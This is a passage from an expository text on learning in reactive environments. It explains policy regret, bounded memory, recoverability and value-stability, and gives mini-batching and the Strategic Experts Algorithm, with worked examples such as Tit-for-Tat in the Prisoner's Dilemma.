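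A player scores more in a given round by defecting, whatever the opponent does in that round, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent uses Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the searcher's previous move.

A searcher who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, a total of

$$5+(T-1)=T+4.$$

The opponent's actual moves were one cooperation followed by $T-1$ defections. Against those moves, constant cooperation would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The searcher's regret is therefore zero. But a searcher who had cooperated from the start would have met cooperation every time and earned $3T$. The policy regret of always defecting is

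$$3T-(T+4)=2T-4.$$

Over 100 rounds, that is 104 points compared with 300. A standard bandit method is unlikely to learn to cooperate, because it credits each payoff to the move made in that round, while the reward for cooperating arrives one round later.

Conversely, always cooperating has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is $2T$, because defecting against an opponent who cooperated every time would have earned 5 a round instead of 3. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players keep their ordinary regret low, their average play can only settle on mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2 a round on the paper's scale. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn 0.6 each, although each player's ordinary regret grows linearly.

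Some opponents do not create this conflict. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a player's algorithm stable if changing the last few moves it saw barely changes its next move, on average. If both players use stable algorithms with low regret, both also have low policy regret. Many standard learning algorithms are stable because each round changes them only slightly. Tit-for-Tat is not stable, because changing the last move it saw reverses its next move. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues object that stability excludes opponents who respond to recent events, which are the opponents that policy regret was needed for.

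Both measures also depend on which alternatives the search is compared with. The formulas above allow only constant choices, and against Tit-for-Tat the best constant choice earns $3T$. A searcher who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns $3T+2$. The difference is trivial here, but when the best plan is to alternate, as it may be with options that need rest, a search can have no policy regret against constant choices and still fall far short of the best sequence. Comparing with all sequences, though, is often too demanding. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) notes that in some environments with short memories and unchanging rules, no search is efficient by that standard.

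### Why no search succeeds in every reactive environment

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that for any search there is a reactive environment in which its policy regret is linear. To construct one, let $y$ be an option that the search picks first with probability $p>0$. Every option gives a reward of 0 in round 1. From round 2 onwards, every option gives a reward of 0 if the first choice was $y$, and 1 otherwise.

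The search earns nothing with probability $p$ and $T-1$ otherwise. Constant use of any other option earns $T-1$ for certain. The policy regret is therefore at least

$$(T-1)-(1-p)(T-1)=p\,(T-1),$$

which is linear in $T$. With $K$ options, the search must pick at least one of them first with probability $1/K$ or more, so an environment of this kind can always cost it at least $(T-1)/K$. Choosing the first option at random reduces the expected loss but can't remove it. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all options pay the same within any given round.

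A better algorithm could not avoid this, because the damage occurs before the searcher has observed anything. The theorem implies that a guarantee has to exclude some reactive environments, but it doesn't show that success is impossible in all of them.

De Farias and Megiddo give an example in which the searcher misses an opportunity instead of causing damage. The game is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The searcher wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent has a secret string of $s$ heads and tails and plays at random for the first $s$ rounds. If the searcher's first $s$ choices match the string, the opponent plays tails from then on, and the searcher can win every later round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random, and the searcher breaks even on average.

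The searcher can consult a set of candidate policies, which the field calls "experts". Each expert plays its own string for $s$ rounds and then heads. One of them has the right string, but the searcher cannot tell which from the opponent's random play. If $s = 10$ and all strings are equally likely, the searcher finds the right expert with probability 1/1,024. After the first ten rounds, finding it no longer helps, because it does no better than the others.

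It is easy to imagine milder versions of these opponents that look less contrived. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a partner who will coordinate on one of two actions. If the searcher plays that action every time, both earn 2 a round. If the searcher ever plays the other one, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that yields 1 whatever the searcher does. A searcher who doesn't know which action the partner expects can do no better than guess, for an average of 1.5. The partner's behaviour is not malicious, and people may well do the same when they stop relying on a colleague who fails to act as expected.

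An environment can also defeat one particular algorithm without permanently punishing any past choice. EXP3, a standard bandit method, picks each option with a probability that depends on past results. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an environment that mimics EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing all options with equal probability and loses a constant amount per round, whereas always choosing any one option would bring the loss per round down to zero over time.

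### Bounded memory

The simplest way to rule out permanent reactions to early choices is to assume that the environment's response depends only on the present choice and the $m$ choices before it. After $m$ periods of the same policy, earlier trials no longer affect the response. From then on, the environment responds as it would if the policy had run from the beginning, which *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls the stationary response. Tit-for-Tat and the running example both have $m=1$.

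Under this assumption, running each option for long enough at a time makes policy regret sublinear (the next section explains how). But even a short memory can make policy regret grow faster than it would with no memory. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, derived how slowly it can grow when the searcher sees only the payoff of the option it used. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

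| Environment | Slowest possible growth | At $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Oblivious, plus a fixed cost for every switch | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Bounded memory | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| No restriction | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

They illustrate the first two rows with an investor who holds one share at a time. If the sums are small, the investor's trades don't move the market, so the market is oblivious. A commission on each trade adds a switching cost, which is the mildest kind of memory.

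The jump from $\sqrt T$ to $T^{2/3}$ comes from switching costs combined with drift. Suppose the payoffs of two options drift up and down together, with one always slightly ahead. A searcher who stays with one option sees only their shared drift, so the only way to measure the gap is to switch. Over a million rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.01. Detecting it takes about 10,000 switches, each with a penalty of 1, while failing to detect it loses 0.01 a round, or about 10,000 in total. If the payoffs instead come from fixed distributions, the searcher needs very few switches, and policy regret can stay close to $\sqrt T$.

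Readers of this literature have to check which kind of regret a guarantee refers to. EXP3 has a published bound of order $\sqrt T$ against "adaptive" adversaries, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that this bound is for ordinary regret. A searcher who relied on it against Tit-for-Tat could end up defecting for ever, and the bound would still hold.

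It also matters whose actions the memory covers, which in the definition above are the searcher's. Suppose instead that the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma remembers both players' moves from the last round only, and cooperates only if both cooperated. If the searcher defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, then sees its own defection and defects again, and so on for ever. Its memory is one round long, yet it never cooperates again, because its own moves carry the information forward. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues show that this kind of message-passing can make sublinear regret impossible even with a memory of one round, at least when the rivals are allowed to react to the history.

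They assume instead that memory fades exponentially. If two histories end in the same $L$ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma=1/2$ and nine shared final rounds, the factor is about 1.001. The condition also applies when the histories share no final rounds, so any action that is possible after one history must be possible after every other. That rules out the grudge-holder and strict Tit-for-Tat, but it can admit versions of both that occasionally make a random mistake. Such a grudge-holder will eventually cooperate by accident, and if the searcher has kept cooperating, this restores cooperation on both sides.

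Fading influence can replace a fixed cut-off in physical systems too. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, let every past decision affect the present loss, but with a weight that shrinks with age. They define the effective memory capacity

$$H_1=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\,\lVert A^k\rVert,$$

where $\lVert A^k\rVert$ is the most that can be left of a decision's influence after $k$ rounds. If influence halves every round, $H_1=2$. If it falls by a tenth every round, $H_1=90$. Policy regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{H_1T}$, and in the worst case no method can do better. This is lower than $T^{2/3}$ for long searches because the searcher knows much more. Kumar and colleagues assume that the searcher knows how influence fades, sees after each round what every decision would have cost, and can adjust decisions smoothly. A firm that only sees its own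 takings can't use this result.

When there are many candidate policies, an opponent's bounded memory may not be enough to make the search practical. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies searches in which each trial is a game of several steps, such as a government learning which taxes to set while citizens respond, for instance by moving to another state. If the rule governing the opponent's responses may change from trial to trial, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the length of the game, even when the opponent remembers nothing. If the rule is fixed, the searcher may still have to try almost every policy, because the response to one policy can reveal nothing about the response to another. With two actions, ten situations and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ policies, about a quadrillion.

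Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call consistency, which requires the environment to respond similarly to similar policies. If the environment also has bounded memory and responds by a fixed rule, policy regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. A searcher with five candidates can try them all without assuming consistency, but someone tuning a controller with hundreds of settings relies on it, whether or not they have checked that it holds.

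### Flexibility and connectedness

De Farias and Megiddo use a condition that sets no limit on memory. An opponent is flexible with respect to an expert $e$ if the expert's average payoff over the next $s$ rounds approaches a fixed number $\mu_e$, whatever happened before:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\;\left|\frac1s\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+s} r_t-\mu_e\right|\;\right]\le\frac{c}{s^{\tau}}\qquad\text{for every history up to round } t_0.$$

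Here $r_t$ is the payoff in round $t$ while the searcher follows $e$, and $c$ and $\tau>1/4$ are constants. If $c=1$ and $\tau=1/2$, the average after 100 rounds is typically within 0.1 of $\mu_e$, and after 10,000 rounds within 0.01. Since the constants don't depend on the history, a test of a given length is equally accurate at any point in the search. De Farias and Megiddo proved that a searcher who follows experts for gradually longer stretches then earns, in the long run, at least as much on average as the best expert would have earned alone. (A later section covers the algorithm.)

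Tit-for-Tat passes easily. If the searcher switches from defecting to cooperating, it scores 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, so its average over $s$ rounds differs from 3 by $3/s$. If it switches from cooperating to defecting, it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its average differs from 1 by $4/s$. An opponent who gives more weight to recent moves may also pass. The grudge-holder fails because cooperation scores 3 a round before the searcher's first defection and 0 afterwards, so there is no single $\mu_e$.

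Neither condition implies the other. Bounded memory allows payoffs to drift for outside reasons, so an expert's average payoff may never settle. Flexibility rules out such drift but allows memory of any length, as long as its influence fades. An environment with bounded memory and no drift is flexible with respect to constant choices, because earlier choices can affect only the first $m$ rounds of each stretch.

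Connectedness is often the easiest way to establish flexibility. Suppose the opponent and the expert each have a finite number of internal states and move between them according to fixed probabilities. Together they form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the present one. De Farias and Megiddo point out that the opponent is flexible with respect to this expert if the chain has a single recurrent class, meaning only one group of states in which the pair can end up and stay, wherever it begins. The grudge-holder and a cooperating expert have two such groups, lasting cooperation and lasting punishment, and which one they are in depends on what happened earlier.

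Many ordinary learners are not flexible. In fictitious play, a partner assumes that the searcher will choose each action as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. Loftin and Oliehoek consider a searcher who plays one action for 1,000 rounds and then changes to another. The new action has a long-run value of 2 a round, but it earns nothing for roughly the next 1,000 rounds because the partner keeps replying to the old one. After 10,000 rounds of the old action, the delay would be ten times as long, so no test of fixed length can give the new action's long-run value at every point in the search.

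For such partners they propose a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if each expert has the same long-run value after any history, with no limit on how long the value takes to appear. In games where both players share the payoff, fictitious play is open-ended with respect to constant actions. However, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no algorithm succeeds against every open-ended partner. In a game with $N$ actions in which the searcher earns 1 for matching the partner and 0 otherwise, some open-ended partner can hold any algorithm's average below the best expert's by nearly

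$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2.$$

That is 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten, and close to 0.5 with very many. The partner achieves this by making the searcher commit to an expert for longer and longer before the partner's behaviour settles. The searcher may commit to the wrong expert, but if it keeps exploring, it never stays with one long enough to learn what that expert is worth.

### Recoverability and value-stability

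Flexibility requires each candidate to recover from the past by itself. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, require only that some policy, not necessarily one of the candidates, can regain the best payoff. If a bad dispatch rule leaves all the taxis at the airport, their condition can still hold even if no candidate could bring them back, as long as the firm could do so some other way.

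An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still achieves the best possible long-run average. For technical reasons, the definition uses the upper long-run average, which is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. A running average that swings forever between 0.2 and 0.9 has an upper long-run average of 0.9.

Value-stability also limits the cost of recovery. Ryabko and Hutter explain it by comparing two people. One has acted optimally from the beginning. The other makes $k$ possibly bad moves, then learns the truth about the environment and acts as well as possible from there. The environment is value-stable if the second person can keep up with the first from step $k$ onwards, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. In symbols, let $G_n$ be the first person's total payoff over the next $n$ steps and $G'_n$ the second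 person's. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every history,

$$\Pr\big(G_n-G'_n> d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)=o(k)$, which means that $d/k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, and where the $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ add up to a finite sum over $n$. A recovery cost of $\sqrt k$ is acceptable: 100 bad steps cost 10 and 10,000 cost 100, so the cost per bad step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A cost of $k/10$ is not acceptable, because it stays at 0.1 per bad step.

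Each of the two main theorems corresponds to one of the two conditions. Both assume that the searcher has a list of possible environments that includes the true one. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- If every environment on the list is value-stable, there is a policy that achieves the best long-run average in all of them.
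- If every environment on the list is recoverable, there is a policy that achieves the best upper long-run average in all of them. Its running average keeps coming back to the best level but may slump in between.

The argument for the first theorem is easiest to follow when nothing is random. The searcher takes as its hypothesis the first environment on the list that fits the record so far, and acts on it until the average payoff is close to what it predicts. The searcher then picks a rival environment with a higher predicted average and acts as if it were real. If the higher payoff doesn't appear, the searcher crosses the rival off. If it does, the searcher returns to the original hypothesis, gets closer to its predicted average, and tests the rival again with a smaller margin of error. This can't go on forever if the original hypothesis is true, because no policy could then keep producing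 the rival's higher average.

After finitely many eliminations, the true environment becomes the working hypothesis. The searcher can't know when this has happened, so it keeps testing more promising alternatives. Value-stability means it can tolerate these tests, because the payoff lost while recovering from them becomes a vanishing share of the total. When payoffs are random, no single observation refutes a hypothesis, so the searcher drops an environment once the observations so far are far less likely under it than under a weighted mixture of all the environments on the list.

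For recoverable environments, the policy is simpler. It cycles through the list, trying each environment infinitely often. Each attempt lasts until the average comes close to that environment's best upper value or the evidence counts against that environment.

Ryabko and Hutter also proved that any ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable. In such a process, the next state and the payoff depend only on the current state and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. This connectedness condition is weaker than the one Glynn and colleagues assume, because it requires only one such policy.

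These results concern what is possible in principle. The theorems give no rate of convergence, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the algorithm as intractable. Value-stability isn't strictly necessary, since some lists of environments without it still allow a successful policy. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) calculates the policy regret of the best possible algorithm in the worst environment of a given class. If that regret is sublinear, a good algorithm exists, though Kumar and colleagues note that the calculation doesn't provide the algorithm.

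One common measure of success does not require recoverability, but it ignores the lasting damage from earlier mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a searcher who repeatedly draws one possible environment at random, according to how probable each now seems, and acts optimally for it for a while. Even in environments with traps, the expected gap between the value of this searcher's policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero. Because the comparison starts from the searcher's present situation, someone who cracks a boiler in the first week and then makes the best possible use of it is optimal by this measure. Regret includes the loss from cracking the boiler, and the paper's proof that regret is sublinear requires recoverability.

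### Why recovery must be fast

Ryabko and Hutter use a small example to show that always being able to get back to the best payoff eventually is not enough for a searcher to succeed. The searcher has two options, plain and slow. In the ordinary environment, plain always pays 1 and slow always pays 0. In an endless series of special environments, numbered $s=1,2,3,\dots$, plain still pays 1, but slow pays 0 until the searcher has chosen plain at least $s$ times and has chosen slow more times in a row than it has chosen plain in total. Slow then pays 2.

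Someone who knows which environment they are in can always recover. In special environment number $s$, they first use plain until its total uses reach at least $s$, and then a long enough run of slow leads to 2 a round forever. But that run has to be longer than all the previous use of plain combined, so the number of rounds needed to recover is proportional to the length of the mistake.

A searcher who doesn't know the environment faces a problem whether they keep testing or stop. After 1,000 rounds of plain, a proper test takes 1,001 rounds of slow. In the ordinary environment, those rounds all pay 0, and the average falls from 1 to just under 1/2. The test rules out special environments only up to number 1,000, so the searcher must later repeat it on a larger scale, and the average falls to 1/2 again each time. A searcher who stops testing will miss a payoff of 2 a round if the true environment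 has a higher number. Between tests the average can climb back towards 1, which is all that the theorem for recoverable environments guarantees.

Another of their examples shows why the time needed to return matters. In a row of slot machines, the first always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. The searcher can move up the row one machine at a time. If moving down also takes one step per machine, a searcher 1,000 machines up needs 1,000 unpaid steps to return, so the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. If a single action leads back to the first machine, as a reset would, the environment becomes value-stable.

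### Judging which condition holds

Restaurant reviews are a convenient example because the way a website calculates its ratings determines which condition holds. Suppose a new restaurant gets one review a day. Customers give it 1 star while its policy is bad and 5 stars once it is good, and business picks up when the displayed rating reaches 4.

| What the site displays | Good days needed after 100 bad days | After 1,000 bad days |
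|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 30 reviews | 23 | 23 |
| Average in which each review loses a tenth of its weight every day | 14 | 14 |
| Average of all reviews | 300 | 3,000 |
| Nothing, because the site removes restaurants after 50 bad reviews | never | never |

In the first row the memory is bounded. In the second it is unlimited but fades, which is enough for flexibility. In the third the restaurant can recover, but not fast enough for value-stability. The fourth is a trap. A searcher who looked only at the first few weeks of bad reviews would hardly notice any difference between the four cases.

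The following questions help to sort out less obvious cases.

1. Would the environment have behaved differently if you had run something else? If not, as with a small investor in a large market, ordinary regret is the right measure and standard bandit methods are safe. If so, use policy regret.

2. What carries the effects forward, and when does it expire? Look for the actual mechanism: stock in a warehouse, drug in the blood, a contract with an end date. A mechanism with a known lifetime is better evidence for bounded memory than a statistical test that found no carry-over, since such tests often miss it. Be suspicious of anything that renews itself, such as a grudge, a blacklist, or a habit that people copy from one another.

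3. Does recovery take longer after a longer mistake? If separate units are available, run a poor policy for one week in some and four weeks in others, then change all of them to the same good policy. If they recover equally fast, flexibility is plausible. If four times the exposure takes about twice as long to repair, the cost may be growing as $\sqrt k$, which value-stability allows. If it takes four times as long, value-stability probably fails. Two durations can't settle how the cost grows in the long run, so the mechanism still matters.

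4. Can the candidate undo the damage itself, or does that take a different policy? In the second case the environment may be recoverable but not flexible. The searcher then has to plan a recovery phase between trials, because waiting for the candidate's own scores to settle won't work.

5. Do similar policies get similar responses? This matters little with a handful of candidates. With thousands, try a few pairs that differ only slightly. If their results after settling are often far apart, results from the policies already tried say little about the rest.

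6. Could any candidate end the search or permanently lower what is achievable, for instance through bankruptcy, injury or the loss of a licence? Past trials can't rule this out, because a search that is still running has by definition not met the worst case. The answer has to come from knowledge of how the system works. If it is yes, none of the guarantees above applies until the searcher has excluded the dangerous candidates, which is the subject of a later section.

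7. Is there enough time? Most of these results concern growth rates or long-run averages. With 20 candidates that each need five days to settle and five more to measure, a single round of trials takes 200 days. A firm with a 100-day season can't complete it, even if the environment meets every condition in this section.

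## Deciding how long to run each candidate

A candidate's score is reliable only once the effects of the previous candidate have faded, so each trial has to run longer than those effects last. But longer trials leave time to test fewer candidates.

In the running example, policy A yields 10 and takes 2 off the next period's payoff, while policy B yields 9 and has no after-effect. Suppose the searcher alternates them in blocks of $L$ periods. Each block of A starts with a 10 and continues with 8s, so it averages $8+2/L$. Each block of B starts with a 7 and continues with 9s, so it averages $9-2/L$.

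| Block length | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

The ranking is right only when $L$ exceeds 4. If a coin toss picks the policy for each block, half the blocks follow a block of the same policy. The averages are then $8+1/L$ and $9-1/L$, and B has the higher average when $L$ exceeds 2.

If carry-over lasts $m$ periods, an analytic washout removes the error by leaving the first $m$ periods of each block out of the average, but this uses up a share $m/L$ of the search. With 1,000 periods, 20 candidates and $m=5$, the choice looks like this:

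| Block length | Usable periods | Blocks per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 5 |
| 25 | 800 | 2 |
| 50 | 900 | 1 |

Running each candidate in one long block wastes the least testing time. But the candidates then run on different dates, so if conditions drift, the ranking may reflect when each candidate ran rather than how well it works. Each candidate can instead run in several shorter blocks, spread over the whole search.

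### Mini-batching

Arora and colleagues, who introduced the term policy regret, found a simple way to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to carry-over. They call it mini-batching:

1. Divide the $T$ rounds of the search into blocks of $L$ rounds.
2. At the start of a block, let the bandit algorithm pick an option.
3. Use that option in every round of the block.
4. At the end of the block, feed the average payoff to the algorithm as if it came from a single round. The algorithm updates once and picks the option for the next block.

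Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the environment has bounded memory, so that a payoff depends only on the present choice and the $m$ before it. Let $R(J)$ be the most ordinary regret the bandit algorithm can have over $J$ rounds. If $L>m$, the policy regret of the mini-batched version is at most

$$L\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{L}\right)+\frac{T}{L}\,m+L.$$

The first part is the algorithm's own regret over $T/L$ rounds, where each round is a block of $L$ steps. Losing one unit of average payoff in a block means losing $L$ units of total payoff.

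The second part covers the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret. The two can differ only in the first $m$ rounds of each block, when earlier blocks still affect payoffs, and by at most 1 per round. There are $T/L$ blocks. The last part covers any rounds left at the end that don't fill a block.

For EXP3, the standard bandit method, $R(J)=C\sqrt J$ with $C=\sqrt{7K\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of options. The first part is then $C\sqrt{TL}$, which grows with the block length, while the second shrinks. Arora and colleagues set $L=C^{-2/3}\,T^{1/3}$, which makes both parts proportional to $T^{2/3}$:

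$$\text{policy regret}\;\le\;(m+1)\,(7K\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The searcher can apply this formula for $L$ without knowing $m$. With ten options, $(7K\log K)^{1/3}$ is about 5.44. If carry-over lasts five rounds, the results are:

| Rounds in the search | Block length | Leading term | Share of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | no guarantee, as the block is shorter than the carry-over | |
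| 1,000,000 | 18 | 327,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 184 | 32.7 million | 3.3% |

A million one-minute rounds take nearly two years, and the searcher could still lose a third of the maximum possible payoff. With fewer than about 35,000 rounds, the leading term exceeds $T$, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the loss. For a carry-over of 50 rounds, that threshold rises to about 21 million rounds.

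Knowing $m$ helps a good deal in choosing the block length. In the million-round search, carry-over between blocks accounts for 272,000 of the 327,000, which suggests the blocks are too short. Blocks of about 85 rounds minimize the sum of the three parts, at about 176,000, or 18% of $T$. Arora and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment for a related problem, lengthening the blocks in proportion to $m^{2/3}$ and dropping the first $m$ rounds of each from the average. Policy regret then grows as $m^{1/3}$, so carry-over that lasts eight times as long only doubles the regret.

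These figures are limits for the worst possible environment, not forecasts. In the running example, B is clearly ahead with blocks of 18 periods, and any reasonable bandit algorithm would soon use B most of the time.

Policy regret grows faster than $T^{2/3}$ in other searches. Mini-batching turns an ordinary regret of order $T^q$ into a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For tuning continuous settings, such as the strengths of a controller's responses, Arora and colleagues start from a method with $q=3/4$ and get a policy regret of order $T^{4/5}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 63,000 after a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$.

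They also cover searches in which the best option changes occasionally, comparing the search with the best sequence that changes option at most $s$ times. With ten options, $m=5$ and five changes, the leading term for a million rounds is more than a million, so a search of that length has no useful guarantee.

### Why a better method cannot improve the rate much

A switching cost is a form of bounded memory with $m=1$, so any limit on what a search can achieve with switching costs also applies to bounded memory in general.

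In the hardest cases, the options' payoffs drift together, which hides the small gap between them, so the searcher has to switch often to find the better one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues modeled this shared drift as a random walk. The one weakness in their proof is that a random walk's payoffs leave any fixed range, while the guarantee for mini-batching assumes that payoffs stay between 0 and 1. In a million rounds, a random walk typically moves about 1,000 steps from its start.

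Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, removed this weakness with a random walk that stays within bounds. An ordinary random walk adds each step to the value from the round before. Theirs adds it to the value from an earlier round. To find that round, they write the current round's number in binary and change the last 1 to a 0. Round 7 (111) builds on round 6 (110), which builds on round 4 (100), which builds on the start.

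In a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most 20 steps, so the walk stays small. A switch is informative only through later rounds that build on a value from before it, and there are at most 20 of those too, so the searcher still needs many switches.

The resulting minimum regret grows as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$. If each switch has a cost of $c$ instead of 1, the minimum grows by a factor of $c^{1/3}$. Dekel and colleagues also worked out how many switches a low regret requires. An algorithm whose regret, leaving out switching costs, is of order $T^{\alpha}$ can be forced to make about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ switches, ignoring logarithms:

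| Regret without switching costs | Switches | Switches at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | $T$ | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

EXP3 without blocks is in the first row, so in a bad environment it may switch in a large share of all rounds.

These results limit how the loss grows, but they hardly limit its size in any real search. For ten options and a million rounds, Dekel and colleagues' lower bound on the loss is only about 11, while the upper bound for mini-batched EXP3 with a switching cost of 1 is about 109,000. A better method could reduce the loss considerably within that range.

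Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact growth rate for switching costs, up to a constant factor. It is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)},$$

slightly below what plain blocks achieve. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and compares average payoffs over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on each side of a switch. Rounds next to a switch are part of every comparison, so they get the most weight. They are the most informative because the shared drift has had little time to change the payoffs.

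This is the opposite of the advice to drop the first rounds of a block. Gan's model penalizes switching, but the previous option doesn't affect the payoff observed afterwards. When it does, the rounds just after a switch are the least reliable. The improvement is also theoretical for now, because with ten options the bound Gan proves exceeds $T$ until the search reaches about two million rounds.

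Seeing more payoffs doesn't always solve the problem either. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues considered a searcher who learns after each round what the payoff of every option would have been in that round. With switching costs alone, regret falls to order $\sqrt T$. But if payoffs can depend on the two previous choices in any way, regret can still grow as $T^{2/3}$. In their example, every option has the same payoff in the current round, and that payoff depends only on those earlier choices. Seeing the current payoff of every option doesn't help, because the searcher still doesn't know what would have happened after a different choice two rounds earlier.

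### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

To set the block length, mini-batching needs to know $T$, and it has no guarantee if carry-over lasts longer than a block. The Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo avoids both problems by lengthening its trials as the search goes on. For every candidate policy, or "expert", $e$, it records the number of times $N_e$ it has chosen that expert and the expert's average payoff per round $M_e$. Both start at zero. Phase $i$ of the search goes as follows:

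1. With probability $1/i$, explore by choosing an expert at random. Otherwise, choose an expert with the highest $M_e$.
2. Add 1 to $N_e$ and follow the chosen expert for $N_e$ rounds.
3. Let $\tilde R$ be the average payoff over those rounds, and update the expert's record:

$$M_e\;\leftarrow\;M_e+\frac{2}{N_e+1}\,(\tilde R-M_e).$$

An expert's $i$-th stay lasts $i$ rounds, so after $N_e$ stays the searcher has followed expert $e$ for $1+2+\dots+N_e=N_e(N_e+1)/2$ rounds. The factor $2/(N_e+1)$ is the latest stay's share of those rounds, which makes $M_e$ a plain average over all of them.

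De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first, which needs no assumptions about the environment, is that in the long run the search earns at least as much per round as any expert earned during its own stays. This guarantee is weak because a mistake early in the search may have lowered every expert's payoff. The second is that in flexible environments, the search earns at least as much in the long run as the best expert would have earned alone.

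The Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat shows why lengthening the stays works. Suppose one expert always cooperates and the other always defects. With the usual payoffs, a stay of $n$ rounds with the defector averages $1+4/n$ per round if it begins just after cooperation, and a stay with the cooperator averages $3-3/n$ if it begins just after defection. Cooperation has the higher average only in stays of at least four rounds, so a method that never stays longer than three may never identify it as the better choice.

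The guarantee applies only in the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. Suppose the first phase picks the defector, which earns 5. The defector's record then falls towards 1 but stays above it, while the cooperator's is still 0, so the searcher tries the cooperator only when it explores at random. If each of the cooperator's turns follows defection, its record is 0 after the first turn, 1 after the second and 1.5 after the third, which is enough to overtake the defector. But exploration becomes rare so quickly that the expected number of these turns reaches three only after about 600 phases, by which time the searcher has defected for nearly 190,000 rounds.

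Lucky early draws or a small change to the start can shorten this a great deal. If the two experts take turns for their first three stays each, beginning with the defector, the algorithm moves to cooperation after 42 rounds unless random exploration intervenes. A fixed number of extra trials at the start does not affect a long-run average.

### How often to explore

De Farias and Megiddo compared other exploration schedules in a follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*. With the original $1/i$ schedule, the number of phases their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of experts and with the desired precision. If the chance of exploring is instead $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the number of phases grows only as a power of each.

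| Chance of exploring in phase $i$ | Expected exploratory phases in the first 10,000 | Long-run result | Later retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/i$ | 10 | matches the best expert | soon very rare |
| $1/\sqrt i$ | 200 | matches the best expert | gradually rarer |
| 5% throughout | 500 | falls short by a margin that depends on the rate | as frequent as before |
| 100% for 500 phases, then 0 | 500 | probably close to the best expert | none |

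Doing all the exploration first gives the best bound for a search of known length in an unchanging environment. The number of phases it needs grows as $r^{1.5}$, where $r$ is the number of experts. But the searcher has to set the precision in advance and can't detect changes after exploration ends. Exploring at a constant rate handles change better, though not as well as the table suggests, because each record $M_e$ averages over every round since the start. A few new results hardly alter a record that contains thousands of old ones.

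De Farias and Megiddo also tried a fixed length for every stay, which saves time because an expert's first 100 stays otherwise take 5,050 rounds. With fixed stays, the number of phases needed grows only in proportion to the number of experts if the searcher explores first or at a constant rate. But fixed stays leave an error that never goes away. In the running example, alternating stays of three periods put A ahead of B by a third of a point, however long the search continues.

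The follow-up also replaces flexibility with a looser idea of an expert's value, the highest long-run average that the expert can secure after any history. Every expert has such a value, so the guarantee no longer requires a flexible environment. But in an unforgiving environment, the value may be low. Against the grudge-holder, who never cooperates again after a defection, constant cooperation has a value of 0 and constant defection a value of 1. The algorithm therefore guarantees only 1 a round, although cooperating from the start would earn 3.

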